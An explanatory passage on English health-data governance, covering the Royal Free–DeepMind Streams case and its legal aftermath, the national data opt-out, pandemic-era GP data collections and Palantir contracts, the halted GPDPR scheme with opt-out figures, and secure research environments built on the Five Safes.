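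The timing had more to do with convenience, since the Royal Free was already sending patient data to University College London, which had been working on a similar alert. When that project ended in 2015, the hospital told its contractor to redirect the feed to DeepMind. It also sent DeepMind a single batch of up to four years of older records. Each time a patient arrived, moved, left or had a test, the hospital's computers produced a message, which could include the patient's name, address and date of birth, and sometimes a clinician's notes. Auditors later counted more than 100 messages for the average patient. DeepMind also received results of blood tests that local GPs had sent to the hospital's laboratories.

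### The agreement and how it became public

Williams dates the agreement between the Royal Free and Google UK to 29 September 2015, while Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law* dates it to 30 September. Data transfers began in October, when DeepMind was still writing the software, Streams, and testing it on invented patients. Streams went live in February 2017, about 16 months after the transfers began.

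The agreement, which called the project Patient Rescue, covered more than kidney care and provided for software to support diagnosis "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". In October 2015 DeepMind asked an NHS ethics committee to approve a study that would use machine learning to predict kidney injury and general deterioration, and the committee approved it in November. In January 2016 the company signed a five-year memorandum with the trust, which was to be its "Anchor Partner" and a main site for developing future projects. Google's lawyers later told the court that only the kidney alert had gone ahead and that DeepMind had used the records for nothing else. Williams found no evidence to the contrary. Even so, anyone who read the documents in 2016 had reason to think that DeepMind wanted the records for more than an alert.

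Nobody had told patients about the transfer or given them a chance to opt out. They found out on 29 April 2016, when Hal Hodson reported the deal in New Scientist. The group medConfidential, which had campaigned against care.data, complained to the ICO. Its *Google DeepMind unlawfully copied the medical records of 1.6 million NHS patients* collects the early replies. Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's co-founder, said that "as Googlers" his team had the best infrastructure for sensitive data. Hugh Montgomery, a professor who advised on the project, called the arrangement "standard business as usual" and said that it was not research. He may have been right about Streams, but DeepMind had obtained approval for a related research study six months earlier.

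In July 2016 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices, found that DeepMind should have registered the app with it, and the company did so in August. Powis (2016), the Royal Free's medical director, sent Caldicott replacement contracts dated 10 November and a privacy impact assessment dated 17 November, about 13 months after the trust sent the records.

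### Why testing did not count as direct care

The Royal Free had relied on implied consent, so its legal case depended on whether testing Streams was direct care. It had not asked for section 251 approval, and it had no other basis for disclosing the records.

Caldicott's 2013 review had defined direct care as work on the "prevention, investigation and treatment of illness" in an identified person, including local checks on the quality of care. Huppert's panel thought this left a grey area, since DeepMind was storing records in case they became useful for someone's treatment. Huppert suggested a third category, between direct care and all other uses, in which organisations would have to log each access and notify patients. Caldicott replied that she had heard no evidence that the definition needed to change.

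Her panel soon found that the hospital's own account weakened its argument. In the National Data Guardian's *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016), a letter to the ICO that October, Caldicott pointed out that the Royal Free had told her it had only tested a prototype on a small scale. No clinician was treating patients with Streams, so nobody could be relying on it for direct care. She also criticised the contract, parts of which read like an agreement between two controllers although DeepMind was supposed to be a processor. The contract did not mention the GP blood tests, for which GPs were the controllers. She planned to suggest that the trust take back the data until it was ready to use the app.

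In December Caldicott told the trust, in the National Data Guardian's *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016), that developing a technology is not direct care, even if the technology is eventually meant for direct care. The Royal Free replied that it had needed the records for safety testing. Her response of 20 February 2017 became the best-known document in the case after Sky News obtained it in May. She wrote that the purpose of the transfer was "the testing of the Streams application, and not … the provision of direct care", as quoted in IT Pro's *Data guardian criticises DeepMind data sharing with NHS*. She considered any help the app gave patients during testing secondary to that purpose, and did not think patients would reasonably have expected the hospital to share their records for testing.

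On 3 July 2017 Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, told the Royal Free in a letter that its processing of patient data did not fully comply with the Data Protection Act 1998. Digital Health reported that she found the trust had breached four of the Act's eight principles.

The first principle the trust broke was one that HSCIC had also broken. The processing was unfair because the trust had not told patients about it, and unlawful because the trust lacked their implied consent and so breached its duty of confidentiality. Denham said, for example, that a patient who comes to the emergency department would not expect an outside company to have access to their record to test a new mobile app.

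The third principle required data to be relevant and not excessive. Denham concluded that 1.6 million records were too many, and the trust had not shown that the test needed them, as Lewis Silkin's *Could a timely PIA have helped save the Royal Free* explains. The sixth principle protected patients' rights, including the right to object, which patients could not use because they did not know what was happening. The seventh required proper safeguards, including an adequate contract with any processor, but the 2015 agreement did not meet that standard.

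### A promise instead of a fine

Denham asked the trust to sign an undertaking instead of fining it, as HSCIC had done after failing to apply patients' opt-outs. Under the terms listed in the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the trust had to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would respect confidentiality in future trials, complete a privacy impact assessment and commission an outside audit. Streams could keep using the records in the meantime.

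At the time, the ICO could fine a controller up to £500,000, but A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* notes that the ICO first had to show a breach of a kind likely to cause substantial damage or distress. The law firm thought this would have been hard to show here. DeepMind had kept the data on secure servers, and investigators had not found that anyone had leaked or sold it. Another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, titled its 2017 piece *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine*. A reader of Digital Health recalled that the ICO had heavily fined a trust whose old hard drives ended up on eBay after it gave them to a certified contractor to destroy.

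Distress was much easier to show in the case of the contractor's drives, because they had gone to strangers. Objections to the lack of a fine for the Royal Free are still understandable, since it had sent the records deliberately. But a fine would not have helped the patients. The ICO pays its penalties into the Treasury, so the hospital would have lost money it might have spent on care, and DeepMind would have paid nothing, because the 1998 Act placed its duties on controllers.

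### What the hospital and DeepMind said

The trust accepted the findings but still defended the test. Royal Free London said that hospitals routinely check new systems with real data and that no responsible hospital would launch one untested. It also said that it had controlled the records throughout, and that nobody had used them for AI research or shared them with Google's other services. Its critics accepted some of this. Denham agreed that the trust was the controller and DeepMind its processor, and Caldicott agreed that new technology needs careful safety testing. Neither criticised the app's use on the wards in 2017.

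They disagreed about the legal route and the quantity of data, and Hughes's evidence to the High Court makes the hospital's case on quantity look weaker. He explained that DeepMind tested the software on thousands of fictitious patients before any clinician tried it. In the last stage, between December 2015 and December 2016, clinicians diagnosed patients in the usual way and compared the results with the app's. He estimated that this involved 200 to 300 people under the care of the kidney team. All the other records were in the system, but nobody opened them through the app. The intrusion was therefore smaller than "1.6 million records" suggests. The trust could also have run the test with far fewer records and sent the rest shortly before the launch, when the app would need everybody's baseline.

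DeepMind expressed more regret than the hospital. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) wrote that the company had focused on what nurses and doctors wanted and neglected its accountability to patients and the public. They added, "We got that wrong, and we need to do better." By then DeepMind was publishing its NHS contracts and had held a public event.

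### The audit and the unsettled boundary

The audit, which the Royal Free commissioned from the London law firm Linklaters, reopened the legal argument in May 2018. Linklaters reported that the trust had not breached confidence in either testing or operating Streams. It considered testing part of direct care because the sole purpose was eventually to treat those patients. It also argued that a disclosure breaches confidence only if it would trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional.

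When Denham asked for her opinion, Caldicott replied that she fundamentally disagreed, because the test should be what the patient would expect (National Data Guardian, 2018). She noted that Linklaters had relied heavily on the Source Informatics case, which concerned anonymised data and came before the Human Rights Act took effect, and that later judgments had moved towards patients' reasonable expectations. She also questioned for the first time whether the live system was proportionate, since it held records on many people and would help relatively few of them. She wrote that the less patients expect a use of their data, the more an organisation must do to bring it within their expectations.

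Caldicott acknowledged that she could not rule on the common law. Williams considered the question in 2023 and took a view between the two positions. She thought the side-by-side test was clearly direct care, because it involved the kidney team's own patients and the same information their clinicians were already looking at. Loading everyone's records shortly before the launch would also have been direct care, since the app could not work without them. But she thought a court might well find that sending them some 16 months early, perhaps for wider purposes, was not. The Court of Appeal then decided the case without defining direct care. Developers who want to test software on real records therefore have Caldicott's strict view, which the ICO shared, and a more lenient one from a judge in a case that never reached trial. The cautious course is to use invented patients for as long as possible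 and get section 251 approval for the rest.

### Results on the wards

The team that designed the kidney service also evaluated it. Streams was one part of the service, in which kidney specialists and critical care nurses responded to alerts, reviewed the patients and followed a set protocol. The evaluators compared patients at the Royal Free Hospital before the launch (May 2016 to January 2017) and after it (May to September 2017), with Barnet Hospital, which did not have the service, as a control. Specialists reviewed half of the alerts within 14 minutes. But patients were no more likely to have recovered their kidney function by discharge, and the evaluators found no effect on deaths.

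The study did find lower costs, which Digital Health reported under the headline *DeepMind's Streams app saves £2,000 per patient, peer review finds*. The figure left out the cost of the technology. As a reader commented, the study had evaluated the whole service and could not show how much the app contributed. Nurses told DeepMind that Streams saved them up to two hours a day, and Hughes estimated that it had issued 52,000 alerts. Clinicians may well have found the app useful, but it remains unproven that patients benefited enough to justify holding 1.6 million records.

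### The reviewers and the move to Google

In 2016 DeepMind recruited nine unpaid outsiders to examine its health work, and they published their first report soon after the ICO's decision. According to IT Pro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"*, they criticised the original agreement but held that data protection and confidentiality during the tests were the Royal Free's responsibility. medConfidential replied that the NHS already had ways to test software without confidential records and that DeepMind had not used them. The panel could ask awkward questions, as Huppert had done, but it depended on DeepMind.

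In November 2018 DeepMind announced that Streams and its team would move to Google Health. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. The hospitals still controlled the records and had to agree to new contracts, so Google could not simply merge the records with its other data. But Streams was now a Google product, which made the promise hard to keep literally. DeepMind also closed the review panel. The Royal Free signed new agreements with Google Health UK in September 2019, stopped using Streams for kidney alerts about two months later and stopped using the app altogether by 31 January 2023.

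Public distrust did not stop Streams. The Royal Free launched it nine months into the ICO's investigation and kept it afterwards, and by July 2017 DeepMind had signed deals with four more NHS trusts. The press coverage exposed a legal defect and led to better contracts. Distrust might have stopped the wider Patient Rescue project, which DeepMind dropped without giving a clear date or reason.

### Prismall v Google

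Andrew Prismall had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free and had not consented to the transfer. In September 2021 he sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone whose records the trust had sent, although the ICO's finding had been against the hospital. He used a representative action, which allows one person to sue for many without their signing up if they all have "the same interest" in the claim. A litigation funder supported his later claim.

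Prismall's first claim, under the Data Protection Act 1998, lasted four months. In November 2021, in Lloyd v Google, the Supreme Court blocked a similar action on behalf of about four million iPhone users. It held that the Act compensated people only for financial loss, injury or distress, which each user would have to prove. Prismall dropped his claim and began another in April 2022 for misuse of private information, a civil wrong for which courts can award damages even when the only harm is loss of control over the information.

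To claim for 1.6 million people at once, his lawyers had to leave out anything that made one patient's case stronger than another's. They accepted that the claim would fail unless even the weakest case in the group had a realistic chance. Williams therefore described the weakest case she could derive from the evidence, an imaginary patient who had gone to a Royal Free hospital once, about nothing sensitive, and perhaps left before seeing a clinician. The record contained a name, part of an address and little or nothing about the illness, and the patient had already posted about the visit on social media. DeepMind had stored the record securely for up to a year longer than necessary, and nobody had looked at it. In May 2023 Williams concluded that this person had no realistic prospect of showing a reasonable expectation of privacy, or of winning more than nominal damages, and struck out the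 whole claim.

The Court of Appeal upheld her decision in December 2024. Prismall's lawyers argued that everything a patient tells a doctor is private, whatever it contains and whoever else knows it. In *Prismall v Google UK Ltd*, Sharp, Davies and Dingemans (2024) agreed that identifiable information in medical notes is normally private, but held that a claim must still be serious enough to succeed. As an example of one that would not be, they described someone who announces online that a hospital has examined their suspected broken leg and found only a bruise.

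To show that patients publicise their own treatment, Google's lawyers produced a newspaper interview in which Prismall discussed his liver transplant to encourage organ donation. Sharp and the other judges called this "not an attractive" argument from a company that had taken patients' data "for its own commercial purposes without the patients' knowledge or consent". They also said that a representative claim for misuse of private information would always be very difficult to bring. *End of the road for representative information law claims* (5 Essex Chambers, 2025) concluded that the judgment probably marked the end of such claims over personal data.

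For the ICO, Denham considered whether the hospital had handled the records properly as a whole, and she held the number of patients against it because 1.6 million was excessive for a test. The courts considered whether each patient had a claim worth money. The large number weakened the patients' case there, since a larger group was more likely to include somebody with almost nothing to complain about.

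The law allows a two-stage claim, in which a court first declares that a company broke the law and the people affected then prove their own losses. Nobody proposed this for Prismall's claim because the first stage produces no damages and the second requires an individual case for each patient, so the process would not have paid for itself.

Patients with fuller records could still sue on their own, and both sides accepted that some might win if they sued in time. The usual limit for such claims is six years. The misuse that Prismall alleged took place between October 2015 and February 2017, so most patients were probably too late by the time the Court of Appeal gave its judgment.

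## Emergency data collection and the halted GP data scheme, 2018 to 2022

In May 2018, the NHS replaced the opt-out that had failed under care.data. The government then set out twice to collect GP records from the whole of England. In 2020 it collected records that included names and addresses, with the support of doctors' leaders. The following year it planned to collect records with codes in place of names, but shelved the plan within ten weeks.

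### The national data opt-out

The national data opt-out began on 25 May 2018 and gave patients the single choice Caldicott had proposed. NHS Digital, the former HSCIC, converted patients' existing type 2 objections into national opt-outs, so 1.6 million people had opted out by July, according to the monthly figures in use MY data's *National Data Opt-Out updated figures* (2021). Patients can opt out or opt back in online, in the NHS App, by phone or through their GP practice.

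The opt-out covers confidential patient information, which the NHS Act 2006 defines as information that identifies a patient and reveals something about their condition or treatment. Health and care bodies in England may not use the confidential information of anyone who has opted out for research or planning unless an exception applies.

The opt-out has wide exceptions. It does not apply to anonymised data or high-level statistics, as Understanding Patient Data explains, so an objector's hospital record, identified by a code, may still reach a researcher if the NHS treats the dataset as anonymous. medConfidential had complained about the same gap in the type 2 opt-out in 2016. The opt-out also does not apply where the law requires a disclosure, including under the orders the national body sends to GP practices under the 2012 Act. A strong public interest, such as controlling an epidemic,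 can override it. Some services have their own exemptions. OpenSAFELY's *National Data Opt-Outs* states that the opt-out does not cover OpenSAFELY, a platform on which researchers analyse GP records. In her 2024–25 annual report, quoted by medConfidential (2025), Byrne, the National Data Guardian, warned that exemptions for planning and operational work mean the opt-out no longer matches what many people believe it offers.

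In *NHS national data opt-outs*, Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024) object that NHS bodies also apply the opt-out to tightly regulated research datasets with the names removed, so studies lose all records of people who opted out.

A patient who registers a type 1 opt-out instructs their GP practice not to let their record leave for anything but their own care, but this does not cover hospital records. The national data opt-out covers hospitals too, but when the law requires a practice to send a record to the national body, it limits only what that body may do with the record afterwards. Anyone who wanted to keep both GP and hospital records out of research therefore needed both opt-outs, and could register only one of them online.

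### The emergency notices

In March 2020 the Health Secretary, Matt Hancock, issued notices under regulation 3(4) of the COPI regulations, the 2002 rules that allow the duty of confidentiality to be set aside. The notices required hospitals and GP practices to share records for the COVID-19 response, whereas section 251 approval only permits disclosure.

*COPI notices extended until March 2022* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four notices. One covered GP practices, local authorities and the health department's national agencies, and two covered NHS England and NHS Digital. The fourth told practices on the two main GP record systems, TPP and EMIS, to release records for COVID-19 research to UK Biobank, a research project with about 500,000 volunteers. Researchers studying COVID-19 no longer needed patients' consent or the Health Research Authority's approval to obtain identifiable records. The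 Department of Health and Social Care reminded recipients in *Coronavirus (COVID-19): notification to organisations to share information* (2020) that data protection law still applied in full.

Ministers extended the notices' expiry date four times, from 30 September 2020 to 30 June 2022. NHS England's *COPI Notice Exit Guidance* (2022) then told organisations how to stop relying on them. Researchers had to get consent or apply under section 251. Teams tracking the disease could continue under regulation 3, which still permitted them to use the records but no longer obliged anyone to supply them. Anyone without another legal basis had to stop and delete the data, apart from records that the official COVID-19 inquiry might want. A narrower notice to TPP and EMIS practices, NHS England and NHS Digital followed in September 2022, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Coronavirus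 (COVID-19): notice under Regulation 3(4)* (2022), and another replaced it that autumn.

The exit guidance did not apply to data that NHS Digital collected under formal directions from the Secretary of State, including the largest set of GP records gathered during the pandemic.

### The pandemic's GP collection

GPES Data for Pandemic Planning and Research (GDPPR) is easy to confuse with GPDPR, the scheme that failed a year later, because the abbreviations contain the same letters. GPES is the General Practice Extraction Service, the software that care.data was meant to use.

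GPs' representatives asked for GDPPR. Early in the pandemic, practices were receiving repeated requests for data, and each practice, as controller, had to decide on every one. The chairs of a joint IT committee of the BMA and the RCGP asked NHS Digital for what they called a tactical solution, and on 15 April 2020 the two bodies backed NHS Digital's proposal to collect the data once, centrally. NHS England (2026) gives this history in its patient notice about the collection.

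NHS Digital collected the data under section 259 of the 2012 Act, the same power that was to have been used for care.data. It took the name, address, postcode, NHS number, date of birth, sex and ethnicity of registered patients and of those who had died since 1 November 2019. It also took coded entries for diagnoses, prescriptions, test results, treatments and vaccinations. The national data opt-out did not apply to the collection, because practices had a legal duty to supply the data, and it generally did not apply to later uses for COVID-19 either. The same legal duty would have allowed NHS Digital to ignore type 1 opt-outs, but it agreed with the BMA, the RCGP and the National Data Guardian to respect them.

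The main safeguard was that GDPPR data could be used only for COVID-19 purposes, but these were broad. They included understanding patients' access to health services "as a direct or indirect result of COVID-19", which could cover much of the waiting list. NHS Digital also consulted the BMA and the RCGP on every request for the data, so the doctors who had asked for the collection could object to uses they thought went too far.

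### The Data Store and the £1 contract

NHS England also needed to know how many beds, ventilators and staff each hospital had. In March 2020 it set up the COVID-19 Data Store, which brought together data from many NHS sources for officials planning the response. NHS England was the data controller. The data was stored on Microsoft's cloud service, where Palantir ran its Foundry software on NHS England's instructions and built dashboards for staff, according to NHS England's *NHS COVID-19 Data Store*. Amazon, Google and Faculty, a British AI company, also worked on it.

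Palantir charged £1 for the first contract, Computer Weekly reported. The company had been trying to win NHS business for months. Emails obtained by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism show that Louis Mosley, who ran Palantir in Britain, had been in touch with David Prior, the chair of NHS England. In January 2020 the two met in San Francisco for a demonstration of the software, with five NHS experts and about ten Palantir staff, according to the Bureau's *Data giant given ‘emergency’ Covid contract had been wooing NHS for months* (2021). In December 2020 Palantir won a two-year contract worth £23.5 million.

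The government had promised to be open about the Data Store, but it did not publish the contracts and the privacy risk assessment until June 2020. Understanding Patient Data wrote in *Data in the time of Covid-19* (2020) that the government published them under threat of legal action, which gave "the impression that there's something to hide".

In February 2021 openDemocracy, a news website, sued over the December contract with the help of Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases about technology. It argued that the contract reached well beyond COVID-19, to Brexit and general business planning, and that the government should have consulted the public. The case ended with a commitment not to extend Palantir's work beyond COVID-19 without consulting the public. Foxglove described this as a concession in *Success! UK government concedes lawsuit over £23m NHS ‘data deal’*. Sources close to the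 deal told the New Statesman that officials had arranged the consultation, a set of citizens' juries, before the lawsuit. Foxglove accepted that some consultation was already planned, but said NHS England had never agreed that wider use of the Data Store would depend on it.

### Why the emergency schemes met less resistance

People could see how the pandemic schemes were useful. Data sharing let the government find the patients most at risk from the virus and advise them to stay at home. GP records also helped the Oxford RECOVERY trial, which found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators. GPs had a practical reason to support GDPPR because it spared them paperwork, and they also had a say in how it worked. *Health data in the headlines* (2026), Understanding Patient Data's analysis of press coverage, says that a "COVID consensus" on patient data has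 since dissolved.

The lack of public objection probably reflects, in part, how little people knew. The public could not read the contracts during the Data Store's first three months, and probably few patients saw the notice about GDPPR. National data opt-outs rose in the autumn of 2020, although NHS Digital's *National Data Opt-out, May 2021* (2021) suggested that inaccurate social media posts were the cause. The total rose by only 71,955 between June 2020 and May 2021.

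Officials had also told people that the emergency measures were temporary. The health department said that after the emergency it would ensure that data in the Data Store were "either destroyed or returned", in line with the law and its contracts. In April 2020 medConfidential warned in *Data from this pandemic, afterwards* (2020) that although Palantir had agreed to destroy its copy, NHS England meant to keep its own. McCann says in *Streeting has betrayed us on health records*, written for the Good Law Project, a legal campaign group, that the promised deletion never happened. Palantir continued to work for the NHS, and NHS England later chose it to supply the FDP.

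GDPPR has no end date. NHS England keeps the data for as long as it considers necessary and was still collecting it from every practice each month in July 2026, according to *GPES data for pandemic planning and research (COVID-19) (GDPPR)*. Directions issued in 2026 also allow it to pass GDPPR data to approved studies if participants have consented, or if a relative or other consultee has advised that they would want to take part. NHS England's *GP data for consented research service* describes this as "a new purpose" for data it already collects. Sam Smith of medConfidential told Pulse that the change broke "the pandemic-only promise".

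He is right about the promise, but the patients affected lose little, since they or someone acting for them agreed to the research. The use of GDPPR data to train an AI model called Foresight caused a more serious dispute, because nobody had asked those patients for their consent.

### GPDPR and its six weeks' notice

The General Practice Data for Planning and Research scheme, GPDPR, was meant to make central collection permanent and extend it beyond COVID-19. The system for collecting GP data was more than ten years old, and NHS Digital wanted to replace some 300 separate collections with one. The Secretary of State issued directions for the scheme on 6 April 2021, and NHS Digital told practices and the public about it on 12 May. Patients had six weeks, until 23 June, to opt out, and the first upload was due on 1 July.

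The dataset would have contained coded entries for symptoms, diagnoses, test results, allergies, referrals, vaccinations and prescriptions. It would have left out doctors' written notes, letters and scans, according to UK Biobank's *General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR)*. Care.data would have sent NHS numbers and postcodes to HSCIC. Under GPDPR, GP software companies would have used a tool from NHS Digital to replace them with codes before the data left the practice, then encrypted the data for transfer. Only NHS Digital could have used the codes to re-identify patients. *General Practice Data for Planning and Research* (2024), a privacy notice for practices to show patients, gives an example of when this might be needed, in which a patient has agreed to join a clinical trial and the researchers need to know which record is theirs.

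Universities, councils, government departments and companies could apply to NHS Digital for paid access to the data. They had to show a legal basis and a health purpose, and an independent group would examine the requests. According to Full Fact's *What's happening with your NHS data?* (2021), NHS Digital said it never shared data with marketing or insurance companies.

The BMA's *Statement on GP data for planning and research* (2021) told practices that they were legally obliged to take part and would remain controllers only of the records in their own systems. As under care.data, practices also had to make sure that patients knew about the collection. NHS Digital gave them a privacy notice to publish, but this time households were not sent a leaflet.

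In *NHS Digital primary care data collection for planning and research* (2021), HDR UK, the national institute for health data science, welcomed the chance to study the whole population safely. The heads of the Health Research Authority and the Confidentiality Advisory Group said in Westmore and Calland's *An open letter* (2021) that they "strongly support" the collection, but they also welcomed its postponement.

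### The objections

Most early criticism was about how people were told about the scheme. According to a Computer Weekly timeline, the Chartered Institute for IT warned on 4 June that NHS Digital was not properly informing millions of people, and three days later a coalition of privacy groups set out to force a delay. Byrne said the public needed clarity about how the NHS would use and protect their information.

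The short notice mattered more because NHS Digital would keep any data it had collected before a patient registered a type 1 opt-out, as Glastonbury Surgery (2021) told its patients. A late opt-out would only stop further collection, so anyone who heard about the scheme in August would have been too late to keep their medical history out of the database. NHS Digital also planned to retire the type 1 opt-out, the only choice that kept a patient's record in the surgery.

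GPs also had practical complaints, because patients had to register type 1 opt-outs with their practice, and staff running a vaccination campaign had to process the forms. The BMA and the RCGP lobbied for a delay, and on 8 June Jo Churchill, a health minister, announced that the first upload would move from 1 July to 1 September. NHS Digital's *Collection of GP Data for Planning and Research to go ahead* (2021) said the extra time would allow it to talk to patients, doctors and charities. Nothing else about the scheme had changed, and on 2 July the BMA and RCGP wrote to the heads of NHS Digital and NHSX, the NHS's digital policy unit, listing matters that needed urgent attention before any collection. Their letter, *General Practice Data for Planning and Research* (2021), said the profession had called for a delay "as a minimum".

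### The rise in opt-outs

By 2021, NHS Digital had stopped publishing opt-out figures monthly and released them only once a year, or when the national rate moved by more than 0.1 percentage points, so its first count for 2021 dates from 1 May. GPDPR made the figures change so fast that NHS Digital resumed monthly counts, in NHS Digital's *[MI] National Data Opt-out, July 2021* (2021) and NHS Digital's *[MI] National Data Opt-out, August 2021* (2021). This table's 1 June count and 1 May rate are calculated from the published figures.

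| Date in 2021 | National data opt-outs | Change since previous count | Share of registered patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 1,650,355 | – | about 2.7% |
| 1 June | 1,757,764 | +107,409 | 2.89% |
| 1 July | 3,032,917 | +1,275,153 | 4.97% |
| 1 August | 3,206,023 | +173,106 | 5.25% |

The rise then almost stopped. Tazare and colleagues put the rate at 5.39% on 1 November. The rate did not return to its earlier level after ministers halted the scheme, and NHS England's *[MI] National Data Opt-out, May 2023* (2023) gives 3,342,755 opt-outs, or 5.35%.

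Most of these people had used the wrong opt-out if they wanted to keep their record in the practice. Only a type 1 opt-out would have done that, and the 23 June deadline applied to type 1 opt-outs. Some may have registered both, and others may have opted out as a protest. The National Data Guardian wrote in *The NHS Federated Data Platform* (2023) that some people used opt-outs to show their lack of trust in a particular programme, most recently GPDPR.

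In August 2026 James Frith, the minister for health innovation, wrote to Layla Moran, who chairs the Commons Health and Social Care Committee, that GPDPR had pushed the national opt-out rate from below 1% to above 5%, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt ...* The rate did pass 5%, but it had not been below 1%. It was 2.71% in July 2018, about six weeks after the opt-out began, and about 2.7% just before NHS Digital announced GPDPR, so it roughly doubled. A rise from below 1% would have meant more than 2.5 million new objectors, but the published counts show about 1.6 million between May and August.

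Frith compared GPDPR with a recent rise of about 60,000 opt-outs in four months, which he linked to media interest in Palantir and the FDP. His comparison still holds after the correction, because 21 times as many people opted out in June 2021 alone.

Tazare and colleagues found that 5.5% of women and 4.4% of men had opted out by the end of June 2021. People in their thirties had the highest rate, 6.4%, and the rate among people in their forties more than doubled in a month. Rates ranged from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham, with no clear link to how poor an area was.

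They then worked out how opt-outs could affect research, using an invented study of a rare cancer in 10 million adults. With everyone's records, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 case to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. If 5% of people opted out at random, the chance would fall to 78%, and if 20% did, to 71%. At the 2021 opt-out rate, the effect of having fewer records is therefore small. A larger danger is that opting out is not random. If people with anxiety and people with the cancer were both more likely to opt out, the remaining records could show a link between anxiety and the cancer that does not exist. Researchers could not check for the error because they cannot see the missing records.

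### The conditions for a restart

On 19 July 2021 Churchill wrote to every GP in England. Churchill (2021), in *GP Data for Planning and Research*, dropped the September date and set no other. NHS Digital would begin uploading only when it had met four conditions:

- It could delete a patient's data if the patient opted out later.
- It had cleared the backlog of opt-outs.
- It had built a trusted research environment, a controlled system in which approved researchers analyse records without taking copies away.
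- A publicity campaign had made patients more aware of the scheme.

Churchill added that no data would be uploaded until the BMA, the RCGP and the National Data Guardian were satisfied with the arrangements for access, and that NHS Digital had withdrawn its legal notice to practices. She postponed the retirement of type 1 opt-outs for at least a year and promised to consult the same three bodies first. The RCGP (2021) and the BMA welcomed the plans.

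The letter gave the scheme's critics something close to a veto. It also suggests that poor communication was only part of the problem. Only one of the four conditions was about telling people more, while the others changed what happened to the data or made the opt-outs work. Byrne has since cited GPDPR as an example of poor communication letting rumours spread, and the six weeks' notice supports her. But even if NHS Digital had explained the original scheme perfectly, it would have had to tell patients that they had six weeks to decide and that it would keep any data it had already collected.

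The main obstacle to GPDPR in the summer of 2021 was a lack of public and professional acceptance. The Secretary of State had signed the directions, practices had their legal notice, and software suppliers had a specification to work to. GDPPR is a suitable comparison for the counterfactual test because it used the same section of the 2012 Act, the same national body and the same practices. It also took more identifying data than GPDPR would have done, yet ministers left it running when they shelved GPDPR. The comparison is imperfect, because GDPPR was set up in an emergency and many patients had probably never heard of it. But it makes the law and the technology unlikely explanations for the halt, and it casts doubt on the idea that stronger technical protection wins acceptance by itself.

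### After the halt

In March 2022 the Secretary of State revoked the directions. NHS Digital's *General Practice Data for Planning and Research revocation letter* (2022) said there would be no new directions until "we have met our commitments in full". NHS Digital set up advisory groups that included patients and doctors' representatives, and began to redesign the scheme. By June 2024 the conditions published in NHS Digital's *About the GPDPR programme* no longer mentioned the backlog of opt-outs, but listed the approval of the BMA, the RCGP and the National Data Guardian as a separate condition.

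By then money was also an obstacle. HSJ's *Huge budget cut imperils flagship GP data scheme* reported that the programme had lost 75% of its budget partway through a financial year and could no longer meet the ministers' commitments. Distrust had stopped the upload, but repairing the scheme required years of spending and the NHS had other uses for the money, so GPDPR might not have started even if doctors and the public had accepted it in 2023.

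Neither ministers nor the NHS appear to have formally cancelled the GP data scheme. On 30 October 2025 NHS England withdrew the technical standard that set out how GP software suppliers should send the data (*Retire GP Data for Planning and Research Standard*, 2025). In February 2026 NHS Digital's *General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR)*, a web page that NHS England now maintains, still said "we are developing" the collection. Without directions, a legal notice to practices or a technical standard, the scheme could not restart as it stands.

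In *General Practitioners*, a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, Ahmed (2026) said that the government would move towards national and regional decisions on access to all NHS data for secondary use, and would change the law where necessary. From April to September the health department consulted GPs and practice managers about the use of patient data, and Byrne chaired the steering group. NHS England's *Engagement with GP and Practice Managers* (2026) describes a survey and webinar for 400 to 500 people, followed by eight hours of discussion for a representative group of 110.

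## Analysing records without releasing them, 2020 to 2026

In July 2021 ministers made a trusted research environment one of the conditions for restarting GPDPR. NHS bodies now usually call this a secure data environment. Researchers analyse the records inside it, whereas HSCIC and its predecessor had sent out copies of hospital data.

### The Five Safes

Most secure data environments in Britain follow the Five Safes, a set of principles for giving sensitive data to researchers, such as a university team that wants to know whether a blood pressure drug damages the kidneys. The Office for National Statistics published the first version, which had only four parts, in 2003 (UK Biobank, 2026).

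**Safe projects.** In its application to the organisation that controls the data, the team explains its question, how the answer could benefit the public, and which records it needs. A committee approves the project, rejects it or asks the team to use less data.

**Safe people.** Each researcher completes confidentiality training. Their university signs a contract, so the data controller can hold the university responsible as well as the researcher.

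**Safe data.** Staff who run the secure environment replace names and NHS numbers with codes and supply only the parts of the record that the project needs. The coded records are usually still personal data in law.

**Safe settings.** Researchers log in from their own desks to a computer inside the environment. They can analyse the records there but cannot copy them to a laptop, and the system logs what they do.

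**Safe outputs.** When the team has a result, it puts the file in a holding area called an airlock. A trained checker from outside the team decides whether the file can leave.

The output check matters most when another control has failed. A researcher who lied on the application or borrowed a colleague's password still needs the checker's approval to take a file out.

### Checking a table

Suppose the team wants to export a table showing, by age group, how many people in one town have a rare kidney disease and how many of them also have hepatitis. Only three of the patients are under 40, and all three have hepatitis. Anyone who knows that a neighbour under 40 has the kidney disease could learn from the table that the neighbour also has hepatitis.

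The checker drops the hepatitis column and hides the 3, but a reader can still recover it by subtracting the other two counts from the total (43 − 14 − 26 = 3). To prevent this, researchers following UK Biobank's guidance round counts to a multiple of at least five and calculate totals from the rounded figures, excluding any hidden counts.

| Age | True count | Exported count |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 3 | hidden |
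| 40 to 59 | 14 | 15 |
| 60 and over | 26 | 25 |
| Total | 43 | 40 |

The same subtraction now gives zero. Rounding also protects people when a team exports the same table twice. If one more person in their fifties received the diagnosis between exports, the true counts of 14 and 15 would reveal the new case, but both round to 15.

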